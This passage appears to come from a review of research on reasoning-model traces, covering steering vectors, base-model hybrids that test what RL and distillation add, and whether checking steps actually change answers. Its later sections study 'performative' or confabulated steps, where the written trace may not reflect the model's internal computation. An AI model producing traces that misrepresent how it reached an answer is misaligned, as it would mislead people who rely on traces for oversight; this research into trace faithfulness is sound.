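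On 50 new tasks, adding a behaviour's vector generally increased the share of the trace that GPT-4o labelled as that behaviour, and subtracting it reduced the share. But GPT-4o may have based its labels partly on wording. In one published example, it labelled "Hmm, let's see" as an expression of uncertainty, although the phrase may just be a way to begin. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling sometimes produced false positives and false negatives.

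The effect of their vector for recalling knowledge is harder to explain by a single word. In their example, a question about drawing two hearts from a deck of cards, the steered model listed the four suits, counted the cards that are not hearts, and stated the formula for combinations before calculating. Steering seems to have changed the content of the trace here, though this is only one example.

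Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used labels that are openly lexical. They split traces at blank lines and sorted the steps by keyword:

- a reflection step starts with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "let me check";
- a transition step starts with "Alternatively" or contains a phrase such as "another approach";
- every other step is an execution step.

They subtracted the average activation of the reflection and transition steps from that of the execution steps, and added the difference to the model's activations at the end of each step as it wrote. In R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, this cut the average response on MATH-500 from 4,526 to 3,154 tokens and raised accuracy from 67.0% to 78.0%. In those runs, the model always chose the most likely next token, which can trap it in loops. When it sampled tokens according to their probabilities instead, accuracy rose only from 79.9% to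 81.6%. Most of the larger gain may therefore come from escaping loops.

### When the model can't write "Wait"

SEAL also addresses the lexical objection by comparing its steering vector with a simpler method that makes words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less likely. Under the simpler method, the model wrote more reflection and transition steps that used different words. Steering reduced these reworded steps as well.

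The first result suggests that the tendency to reflect does not depend on one word, since the model uses other words to reflect when that word becomes less likely. The second suggests that even a direction found using keywords can affect more than the most obvious ones. Consistent with this, a vector built only from the opening words "Wait" and "Alternatively" shortened the traces on MATH-500 about as much as the full version did.

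Still, a vector could suppress a set of related stock phrases without representing reflection. The full vector was built partly from phrases such as "let me check", so it is unsurprising that it reduces their number. A stricter test would build the vector from "Wait" and "Alternatively" alone, then count only the checks that contain none of the listed phrases.

SEAL also makes it harder to argue that successful steering supports unsupervised discovery in particular, because it gets a useful vector from a short list of keywords, while Zhang and colleagues used an SAE to find their reflection features. Both methods also rely on labels. In SEAL, the labels determine the direction, so a consistent difference in wording will affect it. In RISE, the SAE learns its directions first and the labels only select among them. The selected direction can therefore differ more from the labels, but if the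 labels follow keywords, the selection will favour features that do too.

### What does steering prove?

When an LLM judge finds more checks after steering, both explanations already given for RISE remain possible. The direction may represent checking, or only a word such as "Wait" that usually comes before a check. Ma and colleagues make the same point about steering in general, and add that a feature for a word can still be useful for controlling a model. A better judge wouldn't settle the question, because the checks could be real in both cases. A steady increase in checks as steering gets stronger wouldn't settle it either, because a stronger push towards the word would have the same effect.

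Gains in accuracy are no clearer evidence that the features track reasoning. Galichin and colleagues amplified ten features one at a time, and six of the features raised the score on all three benchmarks. The largest gain, from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, amounts to only four more correct answers on 30 problems. They had chosen nine of the ten features because they improved accuracy on MATH-500, one of the three benchmarks, so some of the gain on MATH-500 is probably luck. A feature that tracks only words could also improve accuracy, if writing "perhaps" or "wait" more often leads the model to consider more possibilities.

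A loss of accuracy is equally hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues amplified three features in Gemma-3-12B with the same formula and strength, and accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%, respectively. They describe the overall effect as minimal changes or degradations, but the first two drops are large. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the steering may have stopped the model from giving usable answers, in which case the drops would be weak evidence of what the features represent.

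A few further tests would help to separate the two explanations:

| Test | If the direction stands for checking | If it stands for "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Push the activations equally far in a random direction | Few extra checks | Few extra checks |
| Steer while blocking all the stock phrases | Checks still increase | Checks hardly increase |
| Insert "Wait" as often as the steered model writes it, without steering | Fewer useful checks than with steering | About as many useful checks |
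| Put errors into the trace | Steering corrects more errors than inserting "Wait" | Both correct about as many |

The random direction is a necessary control because any large push could confuse a model and make it hesitate. It tests whether this particular direction matters, but it does not separate the two explanations. The next section describes an experiment with such a control on a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model.

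The counts should also depend as little as possible on wording. One way to achieve this is to delete stock phrases before the judge reads a step. Without "Let me check this", sentence 4 of the invented trace still compares two results and finds a mismatch. Without "Wait", "Wait, so the total is 50" is a plain statement, which the judge should no longer count as a check.

The test with errors may be the most informative, because it measures whether the model catches mistakes, which is the purpose of checking. Researchers could change "60 / 3 = 20" to "60 / 3 = 25" in half of the traces and let the model continue from there. A direction that represents checking should make the model correct the false result more often without making it abandon the true one. If the model only writes "Wait" more often in both halves, and corrects no more errors than it does when someone inserts the word, the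 simpler explanation is that the direction represents the word.

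## What do the discovered behaviours show about what training adds?

Reasoning models check their work and reconsider more often than the base models they came from. Training may have created these behaviours, or it may have taught the model when to use ones the base model already had. Counting behaviours can't show which explanation is right, because checks would become more frequent in either case.

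Venhoff and colleagues tried to reproduce the performance of reasoning models by steering base models. They left a base model's weights unchanged and added only a set of steering directions and a signal for when to use each one. If this hybrid performs as well as the reasoning model, training may have added little more than a way to time behaviours the base model already had.

### Building the hybrid

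The experiment starts from the small sparse autoencoders (SAEs) described earlier, which sort a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories. For each category, Venhoff and colleagues needed a direction that works in the base model. They found it in four steps:

1. The reasoning model answers 9,794 training questions, about half of them from MATH, in up to 2,048 tokens each.
2. The base model reads each answer. A program marks every position where the base model's most likely next token differs from the one the reasoning model wrote.
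3. At each marked position, the SAE reads the reasoning model's activation. Its strongest feature gives the category.
4. Training adjusts that category's direction so that adding it makes the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's token.

The steered activation is

h′ = h + α(h, c)·v_c,

where h is the base model's activation, v_c is the direction for category c, and α is a strength of zero or more. A small network, trained along with the directions, calculates α from the activation and the category.

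The base model writes the answer to a new problem, while the reasoning model also predicts each next token from the same text. The program intervenes only when their predictions differ. It uses the SAE to select a category and adds the matching direction to the base model's activations, and the base model then generates the next token.

Suppose the base model has just reached the wrong total of 50 in the problem about multiples of 2 and 3. Its most likely next word might be "The", to state the answer, while the reasoning model's might be "Let", to begin a check. The SAE might assign the category Verifying Intermediate Results, and the program would then push the base model towards checking. The base model would still have to write the check itself, with further pushes wherever the two models differ on the next word.

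### How much of the gap does it close?

The measure of success is

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base),

where each term is an accuracy. On GSM8K, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scores 69.5%, its RL-trained version ORZ-32B scores 97.2%, and the hybrid scores 95.5%. The hybrid has gained 26.0 of a possible 27.7 points, so it recovers 94% of the gap.

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models were trained with RL, four with distillation, and QwQ-32B with both. In the ICML 2026 version of the paper, they report an average recovery of about 76% for the RL pairs and 11% for the distilled ones. The 11% covers GSM8K and MATH500. Including their third benchmark, a further 1,000 MATH problems, lowers it to 8.5%. The program steered about 5 to 12% of tokens in the RL pairs and 12 to 24% in the distilled ones, so too little steering does not explain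 the distilled pairs' low recovery. They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

Recovery percentages can be misleading when the gap is small. In an earlier version of the experiment, one hybrid gained 1.8 points on GSM8K, where the gap was 2.2 points, so its recovery was 82%. Gap sizes also differ between the smaller RL and distilled pairs, so their averages are hard to compare.

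The comparison at 32 billion parameters avoids this problem because ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B share a base model and have similar gaps on MATH500, about 35 and 37 points. The hybrid recovers 60% of the gap for ORZ-32B but only 15% for the distilled model. This is good evidence that the two kinds of training differ in some way, but not yet that one teaches timing and the other adds new behaviours.

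### Which parts of the hybrid matter?

In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, Venhoff and colleagues removed or scrambled parts of the hybrid. They used QwQ-32B on MATH500, where that version of the hybrid worked best. That version also had a general direction, trained on reasoning traces chosen at random, regardless of category.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 0% |
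| General direction only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General direction, with random directions for the categories | 77.2% | 60% |
| General direction, with trained directions but a random category each time | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 100% |

The trained directions add 7.6 points when the SAE selects the category and 1.0 when the category is random. Random directions add almost nothing. This supports the claim that the right direction has to be applied at the right time. However, the same base model scored 59.4% in another row of the results, four points lower than in this comparison, so the margin is not huge.

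However, the general direction alone provides 13.4 points of the hybrid's 21.0-point improvement, and it contains no information about which behaviour to use or when. Most of the improvement in this test therefore came from making the base model write more like a reasoning model. The final version trains only the category directions, but each of them could have absorbed some of the same general effect.

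### How the claim changed

The first version had no model trained by RL alone. Its five reasoning models were the four distilled ones and QwQ-32B.

| | October 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 5 | 9, including four trained by RL alone |
| Base model's prompt | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | Contains only the question and a request to answer it |
| Strength of steering | The program tries several strengths and keeps the token the reasoning model finds most likely | A small network sets it |
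| Recovery for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on MATH500 | 57% | 15% |
| View of distillation | May mainly teach timing | Adds new behaviours |

Venhoff and colleagues therefore reversed their view of distillation between versions, and the result for the same pair of models fell by almost three quarters. The old way of setting the strength probably explains part of the fall, because it let the reasoning model choose among several possible tokens, which helps a good deal. When Venhoff and colleagues gave the Qwen-14B hybrid a wider range of settings, its recovery on MATH500 rose from 39% to 58%. The wider range may have included better strengths, but it also gave the reasoning model more tokens to choose from.

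Qwen2.5-32B scored 92.6% on GSM8K with the step-by-step prompt and no steering, and 69.5% with the shorter prompt. Other settings may also have differed, but if the two scores are comparable, asking for step-by-step reasoning closes 83% of the gap to ORZ-32B, compared with 94% for the hybrid.

Venhoff and colleagues shortened the prompt so that any reasoning would come from the steering and not from the instructions. This is reasonable, but the reasoning models' prompts still asked for step-by-step reasoning, so part of the gap may come from the prompts and not from training. The categories used most often for ORZ-32B on GSM8K were Problem Decomposition and two kinds of calculation, which together made up 55% of steered positions. On these easy problems, the hybrid may do little more than get the base model to write out its working.

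The ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B hybrids use the same base model and the same short prompt, so the prompt doesn't explain the contrast between the two. But the prompt makes the high recovery for RL less impressive, and it would be useful to compare every pair with the unsteered base model given a step-by-step prompt.

### Does RL teach only timing?

The hybrid uses the reasoning model at every token, so it does not show that a base model could reason well with simple rules for when to use each behaviour. The reasoning model might work out most of the solution internally and pass some of it on through its choices.

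Having only 15 steering directions doesn't rule out the reasoning model passing on answers through the choice of direction, though nothing suggests that it does. In the first version, Venhoff and colleagues argued that 15 directions contain too little information to dictate the right tokens across hundreds of problems, but the choice of direction at each steered token also carries information. If an answer has 1,000 tokens and the program steers 120 of them, choosing among 15 categories each time, these choices can carry up to 120 × log₂ 15, or about 470 bits, while a whole number from 0 to 999 needs only 10 bits.

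*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler hybrid of Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it that the team trained with RL. The base model generates the text, but wherever the two models' most likely tokens differ, the hybrid uses the RL model's token, which happens for about 4% of tokens. On 120 AIME problems, the hybrid's accuracy was 18.4%, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the RL model, so it recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL.

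This program uses no SAE, categories or steering directions. The high recovery Venhoff and colleagues found in their RL pairs could therefore reflect a more general fact, that RL changes few of a model's preferred tokens, and is not by itself evidence for their categories. Comparing the two methods on the same models would show how much of the benefit comes from the categories.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also examined the borrowed tokens in 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Of the tokens that changed the text, 74.7% were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings, pauses such as "Wait", or the prefix "Re". Most of the tokens do not look like the start of a recognisable behaviour, although some ordinary words may start a different kind of step.

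Simple rules for inserting "Wait" did not help. One rule inserted it wherever the base model began a new section straight after a formula, and accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. The RL model writes "Wait" almost six times per answer, so this result fits the view that timing matters. But Zhang, Lu and colleagues also found that the base model's confidence already indicates where RL changes its predictions most, and that choosing the right token at those places is harder. If so, "learning when" is too narrow a description, because RL also improves what the model writes at important choices.

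They suggest a more direct test but did not run it. The test would keep only the borrowed tokens that signal reflection, where the RL model places them, and compare the result with a rule that inserts such tokens equally often. If timing is what matters, the RL model's placement should work much better than the rule.

### When the gain is in the format

Some of what RL adds may not be reasoning. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a single SAE on activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and from later stages of its RL training. Because all stages share one SAE, each feature has the same meaning throughout, and features don't have to be matched between separately trained SAEs.

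RL changed only about ten features substantially. The features it strengthened respond to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and the boundaries between steps. Du and colleagues then added the strengthened directions to the original model and measured its strict accuracy, which requires the correct answer in the required format, and its lenient accuracy, which ignores the format.

| | Original model | Steered | After RL |
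|---|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Answers in the required format | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Lenient accuracy changed only modestly. Steering reproduced the effect of RL, but that effect was mostly to put answers where the grading program could find them. A hybrid model could also recover a large share of a gap mostly by changing where answers appear, so Venhoff and colleagues' results would be more informative with a lenient score alongside the usual one.

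Longer training, however, seems to have improved the reasoning itself, since lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 more steps. Du and colleagues also found a set of arithmetic features whose removal greatly reduced accuracy, but adding these features to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain from RL. In any experiment of this kind, a fixed direction may fail to reproduce an ability even when the features behind that ability matter.

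### Does distillation add new behaviours?

That warning applies especially to the distilled pairs, where the conclusion depends on low recovery, which could mean either that the base model lacks the behaviours or that the experiment did not find good directions for them.

As a second piece of evidence, Venhoff and colleagues report that when they trained the directions, the error in predicting the reasoning model's tokens fell much lower for RL-trained models than for distilled ones. However, the difference could be stylistic, since an RL-trained model's wording may stay closer to the base model's. A direction may not reproduce well the phrasing that a distilled model copied from its teacher, even if the base model can perform the same steps in its own words.

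The training data may also put distilled models at a disadvantage, because the directions come from the first 2,048 tokens of each answer and distilled models often write much more. In SEAL, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged more than twice that length on MATH-500. The directions may therefore reflect how distilled models start on a problem more than how they check and revise their work later.

Some of the taxonomies also look too coarse for this purpose. In the hybrid for the distilled 14-billion-parameter model, 82% of the steered positions on MATH500 belonged to Problem Restatement and 17% to Metacognitive Markers. Steering a base model to restate the problem repeatedly is unlikely to improve its answers much, so poor recovery in this pair is weak evidence about whether the base model can verify a result or try another method.

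Independent evidence suggests that distilled models take on their teacher's habits. *ReJump* (2025) represents a trace as a tree with jumps between its parts. On MATH-500 and a number puzzle called Game of 24, the structure of distilled models' traces was usually closer to the teacher's than to the base model's. But a model could produce this structure by arranging steps it already knew in the teacher's order, in which case training would again have changed only when the model uses them. Harrasse and colleagues' finding that imitation alone can increase the number of regimes is ambiguous for the same reason.

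### An old representation with a new use

A study of backtracking suggests that finetuning can repurpose representations the base model already has, so a behaviour need not be simply "new" or "already there". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They ran the distilled model's traces through both models and had GPT-4o mark where backtracking occurred. For each model, they then computed a difference-of-means direction from activations about 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began.

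The direction from the base model made the distilled model write words such as "wait" more often, and it worked about as well as the distilled model's own direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither caused backtracking in the base model.

The direction also did not appear to work by directly making "wait" or "but" more likely, so the simple lexical explanation is less plausible here than for RISE, where steering was applied at the last layer. Adding random noise to the activations also increased "Wait" somewhat, but much less than the direction did.

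Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something relevant to backtracking, and that training gave this representation a new use. The representation might, for example, encode that the current approach is going badly. Both models would then have this information, but only the distilled model would stop and reconsider.

This partly supports Venhoff and colleagues' final view, since distillation did add something. But it also suggests that distillation did not build backtracking entirely from scratch. Learning to respond to an existing signal could even be called learning when to backtrack. To tell whether distillation taught the model how to backtrack or only when, we would need to know whether the base model can backtrack in response to some other signal.

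The test on the base model is also limited because it counted only "wait" and "hmm", so it would have missed any reconsidering expressed in other words. Ward and colleagues studied only one pair of models and found that backtracking sometimes occurs without this direction, so they present the result as proof that such representations exist, not as a full explanation.

*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) looked for new features more directly. It uses a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but is trained on two models together, to separate features found only in the base model, features found only in the fine-tuned model and features found in both. Most features were shared, but an unusually large number of those that most reduced the probability of "wait" belonged only to the fine-tuned model. Some of the features that most reduced it seemed to correspond to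 restarting or ending the reasoning. This is some evidence that fine-tuning adds features, although a feature can also look new if training has only rotated its direction.

Cheng and colleagues compared two modes of the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one in which it reasons before answering and one in which it goes straight to the solution. The most active feature in the reasoning mode responded to intermediate calculations and phrases such as "Let's see", while the most active in the direct mode responded to mathematical formatting.

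We can't tell from this comparison what training added, because both modes belong to the trained model and the study includes no base model. The reasoning features could have come from the base model or from distillation. Cheng and colleagues also trained a separate SAE for each mode, so a feature found in one might have a counterpart in the other.

One of their results does agree with Du and colleagues' work, in which reasoning and formatting were also hard to separate. Suppressing any of three highly active features in the reasoning mode left at most 10% of answers in the required format. But suppressing such active features might disrupt almost anything the model writes, and in one case it made the output more than five times as long.

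### Problems the base model never solves

Another way to look for new abilities is to count problems that only the reasoning model can solve. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models overtake their RL-trained versions when k reaches the hundreds. This suggests that RL mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

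Later results fit this pattern. Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards when it always chose the most likely next token. Without RL, the model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In the AIME experiment, the base model solved 61.6% of problems with 256 attempts and the RL model solved 61.4%. The base model solved 67.5% when it borrowed tokens from the RL model. The RL model's choices may therefore be more useful than its own score suggests, perhaps because its answers have become less varied.

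A model given many attempts can also succeed by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 23% chance of finding the right answer within 256 attempts. A fair count of solved problems would have to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

The opposite error is to count a problem as impossible for the base model after too few attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finishes all eight of its attempts and gets every one wrong. This sensibly excludes problems on which the base model ran out of tokens. But eight attempts are still too few, because a model that sometimes solves a problem can easily fail eight times in a row. Harrasse and colleagues' steering test also uses too few attempts.

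The evidence for new abilities is stronger on artificial tasks, which give researchers more control. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses problems built from a fixed set of rules. The base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem, but after RL it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. RL first strengthened the basic steps and then combined them into shorter procedures. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that RL builds new reasoning paths from smaller tasks that the model can already solve.

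These results do not show how often the same thing happens in ordinary training, where the base model has already seen much mathematics. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used RL to train a model on a single problem in each run. None of the trained models solved any MATH-500 problems in the hardest group, which the base model had failed in all eight attempts. Training on one problem is an extreme case, though, and broader training might do better.

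The dispute is partly about what counts as new. A procedure can be new even if every step in it is familiar, but the SAE categories describe single sentences rather than whole procedures. If RL taught a model to combine calculations and case-by-case evaluation into a method its base model never uses, the hybrid experiment would show only familiar categories in a different order.

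## Do the behaviours do the work they appear to do?

A step labelled "verification" could matter in several ways. Traces that contain such steps might end in correct answers more often. The step might itself change the answer by exposing an error. It might also show a reader the computation that produced the answer. Researchers call the degree to which a trace does this its faithfulness.

A step can have one of these properties without the others. If the model in the invented trace had reached 40 immediately and then confirmed it on a smaller case, the check would accompany a correct answer without changing it. If the model had already settled on 40 internally when it wrote "Wait, I counted 6 twice", that sentence would be true but would not show how the model found the answer.

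### Do the behaviours go with correct answers?

The broadest evidence outside ReasonOps comes from Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*. They collected 15,282 traces from eight reasoning models and seven other models, all with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks consist of text and three include images. GPT-4o marked each trace for nine behaviours. The list is handmade, but it overlaps with what the unsupervised methods find. For each behaviour, they calculated

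lift = P(correct | behaviour present) − P(correct | behaviour absent).

If 80% of the traces with a behaviour are correct and 70% of those without it, the lift is 10 percentage points.

The table shows six of the nine behaviours. The frequencies are for MATH-500, and the lift covers all three text benchmarks. The last column shows the average difference in accuracy between attempts at the same problem with and without the behaviour. These attempts came from the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, which tried each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times.

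| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Other models | Lift (points) | Same-problem difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 54.6% | 12.5% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Testing hypotheses | 42.8% | 12.8% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Acknowledging uncertainty | 43.5% | 8.1% | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Planning | 91.2% | 92.3% | +26.3 | +12.0 |
| Confidence calibration | 66.1% | 67.9% | +79.6 | +30.5 |
| Knowledge alignment | 78.9% | 74.4% | +80.3 | +59.6 |

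Confidence calibration means that the certainty expressed in a trace matches the strength of its reasoning, and knowledge alignment means the trace uses the right facts or framework. Reasoning models differ most from other models in the top three rows, where the lift is low. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that reasoning training does not favour the behaviours most closely linked to success.

This conclusion depends on how GPT-4o assigned the labels. It had the correct answer to each question, and it marked only 0.6% of the incorrect text traces as calibrated. This percentage should be much higher, because a model that expresses doubt about weak reasoning is well calibrated even when its answer is wrong. The label seems to mean something close to "confident and right", so an 80-point lift is unsurprising.

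More generally, the behaviours with the highest lift describe how well the model reasons, while self-correction and hypothesis testing describe what it does. On the image benchmarks, mentioning what is in the image had a lift of −3.3 points, but making accurate claims about it had a lift of +60.9. Reasoning training increases how often a model performs these activities more than how often it performs them well. This is a warning for unsupervised discovery, which also groups steps by kind and not by quality.

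The same-problem comparison is more informative for the descriptive behaviours. Acknowledging uncertainty is no longer associated with wrong answers, so its negative lift probably arises because hard problems produce both doubt and errors. Self-correction looks more useful than before, because when this model attempted the same problem several times, the attempts in which it corrected itself were considerably more accurate.

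This may not hold for larger models. In the reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, the lift of self-correction on one mathematics benchmark fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion. The larger model still corrected itself in 61.3% of its traces.

Nyandwi and colleagues also report that self-correction is associated with recovery. Among traces with at least one detected failure, accuracy was 39 percentage points higher for those with self-correction. But their list of failures includes the "lucky guess", a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, so every lucky guess counts as a recovery. Traces without a detected failure were 96 to 99% accurate. Combined with the overall accuracy, this implies that about 12% of the reasoning models' MATH-500 traces were recoveries, while 7.9% of all their traces were lucky guesses. Roughly two thirds of the recoveries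 may therefore have been lucky guesses. On the text benchmarks, self-correction was about twice as common in lucky guesses as in sound traces, which would inflate the 39-point difference.

In a small experiment that goes beyond correlation, a prompt telling Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 80.2% on MATH-500 and from 58.4% to 46.3% on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro. Doubt that arises naturally may not have the same effect. A prompt asking for calibrated confidence, suitable knowledge and awareness of missing information raised MATH-500 accuracy to 90.6%, but confidence calibration rose by only 3.4 points, so it is unclear which part of the prompt helped.

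### Measuring the influence of one sentence

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) uses resampling to measure how much a particular sentence affects the answer, which comparing whole traces can't show. The model continues 100 times from the point just before the sentence. The paper takes the continuations in which the new sentence has a different meaning from the original, and compares their final answers with those of continuations that include the original sentence. The more the two sets of answers differ, the more the sentence matters.

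In sentence 5 of the invented trace, the model notices that it counted 6 twice. Suppose 90% of the continuations with this sentence end in 40. If 85% of the continuations with a different sentence in its place also end in 40, because the model usually notices the mistake a little later, sentence 5 has little influence. If only 30% do, sentence 5 has a lot of influence. Deleting the sentence and asking for an answer immediately would miss this difference, because the model would have no chance to notice the mistake later.

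Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences about planning and backtracking tended to matter most, and that calculations and recalled facts mattered less. This is the best support for the idea that behaviours such as backtracking affect the answer. Calculations can still be important, because the method measures how much the answer depends on which sentence the model writes at a given point. If a model always divides 60 by 3 at a certain point, nearly every replacement sentence will lead to the same division, so the original sentence gets a low score even though the answer depends on the division.

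### Most checks confirm what the model already had

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label the steps of four reasoning models on four sets of mathematics problems. Steps that monitored or revised earlier reasoning often made up a third or more of a trace. They were most common on MATH-500, although its problems are easier than those from AIME. In Qwen3-8B, 40 to 58% of these steps rechecked an earlier result, and about 85 to 95% of the rechecks found no error.

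This fits the ReasonOps finding that most "wait" passages re-check a single point. But a check that confirms a result is not necessarily wasted, because its outcome isn't known in advance. If a trace contains 20 rechecks and 10% of them find an error, the model still catches two errors.

Long and colleagues therefore tried to predict which checks are unnecessary. They collected earlier rechecks by the same model and labelled each by whether it had found an error. When the model begins a recheck, their program looks up similar ones, and if those rarely found anything, it inserts a short text telling the model to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy. Many checks can evidently be skipped without harm. The result does not show that checking as a whole is useless, because the program keeps the checks most likely to find an error.

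### Steps after which nothing changed

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim, based on nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, three of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and seven benchmarks. After each step, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's output stage to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between, to get a probability for every possible next token. They considered the model committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps.

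Li and colleagues call the most common kind of disagreement a "confabulated step". They examined 1,704 of these steps in 314 traces, and the model's committed answer did not change during any of them. They argue that real verification would have led to a revision at least occasionally, so these steps are probably empty text produced after the model has settled on an answer.

How the steps were selected makes this result much weaker. A step qualifies only if the probability of the correct answer changes by less than 0.02. The average probability in these 1,704 steps was 0.851, and a qualifying step starting there would leave it above 0.831, so the same answer would stay in the lead. A check that exposed an error would have moved the probability further, putting the step in another category. The finding that the answer never changed is therefore largely true by definition and doesn't show how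 often checks change an answer.

The category of confabulated steps also includes steps that do not fit the name. A disagreement can arise because the text has stated the answer while the logit lens still gives it a low probability. In Gemma 3 27B, whose design compresses the probabilities, all 5,880 disagreements counted as confabulated steps. Li and colleagues estimate that 85.4% of confabulated steps occurred in traces where the internal signal was not at least two steps ahead of the text. "The model had already decided" may be the wrong description of many of these steps.

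### Cutting and replacing the flagged steps

Li and colleagues ran two further tests in which they altered the text. In one, they cut 2,088 traces at a confabulated step and asked for the answer immediately. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step in the same trace, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. On MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, accuracy was practically the same as after the nearby cuts.

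Traces with several confabulated steps were cut at the step where the correct answer had the highest probability. A model is more likely to answer correctly from that point than from a random one. Comparing the cut traces with the complete ones would be more informative, because it would show whether the text after the cut was needed.

The other test is better. They left the trace complete but replaced the text of one confabulated step with a confabulated step from another problem. Over 1,733 traces, this lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which is not a detectable effect. Replacing a nearby or random step lowered it by about 2 points. The flagged steps seem to matter less than others, but replacing a single step of any kind usually had little effect, perhaps because the model can usually recover what it needs from the rest of the trace. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, replacing a flagged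 step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so at least some of these steps matter.

### Checks that correct a step

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied checks by turning each trace into a graph. Each node is a short piece of reasoning, and each link shows how a later piece uses, checks or contradicts an earlier one. In the invented trace, sentence 6 would link to sentence 7, which uses its result, and sentence 5 would link back to the total of 50 that it rejects. Four people annotated 31 traces, with high agreement. Language models then annotated 1,260 traces from three reasoning models and two other models, covering competition mathematics, science questions and debating topics.

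Traces averaged 19.1 checks in the middle of the reasoning and 6.1 checks of a final answer. When the model explicitly corrected an earlier step, an LLM judge rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements as correct. The replacements were also more likely to contribute to a correct final answer (20% versus 5%).

These figures show that corrections usually improve a trace, but the improvement is smaller than it may sound. If each correction replaces one step, the judge considered both the original and its replacement correct in at least 48% of cases (64 + 84 − 100). Some of these corrections may have changed only the method or wording, and in others the judge may have been wrong. Only 20 to 36% of the corrections could have replaced a wrong step with a right one.

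This is compatible with the finding that the answer never changed in the flagged steps, because the studies selected different kinds of steps. Li and colleagues selected steps at which nothing changed, and Lee, Agarwal and colleagues selected checks that ended in a correction. Neither selection shows what a typical check does. The labels from Long and colleagues come closest to showing this. They suggest that a typical check changes nothing, but that 5 to 15% of rechecks on mathematics problems find an error.

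In the reasoning models' graphs, 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 6.0% led to a correct answer anyway, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one.

These links show how the text fits together, which may differ from how the model computes. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues tested this with a second measure from Bogdan and colleagues, which blocks the model's attention to one step and records how much the predictions for a later step change. In QwQ-32B's traces on AIME problems, this measure was not significantly better at finding the links in the text than guessing the nearest steps. Either the model does not rely on the steps its text appears to use, or the measure works poorly over long distances, and the experiment doesn't show which.

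### When does the model settle on an answer?

Okcu and colleagues examine the timing most closely, in a study of gpt-oss-20b. The model has to cross a 9 × 9 grid, pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before every move, it sees the whole grid and whether it holds the key, but not its previous moves. It then writes a reasoning trace (median length 1,480 tokens) and chooses left, right, up or down. The researchers know which moves are best in every position, which is rarely possible for ordinary text.

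At up to 80 points in each trace, they interrupted the model, added a fixed text that forces an answer, and read the probabilities of the four moves. They count the model as committed from the earliest point after which its most probable move stays the same. For example, if the most probable moves at six points are up, left, up, left, left and left, the model commits at the fourth.

Over 1,276 decisions, the median commitment came 49% of the way through the trace. The average probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence expressing commitment to the move. The preference settled before that sentence in all but one case, with a median lead of 523 tokens.

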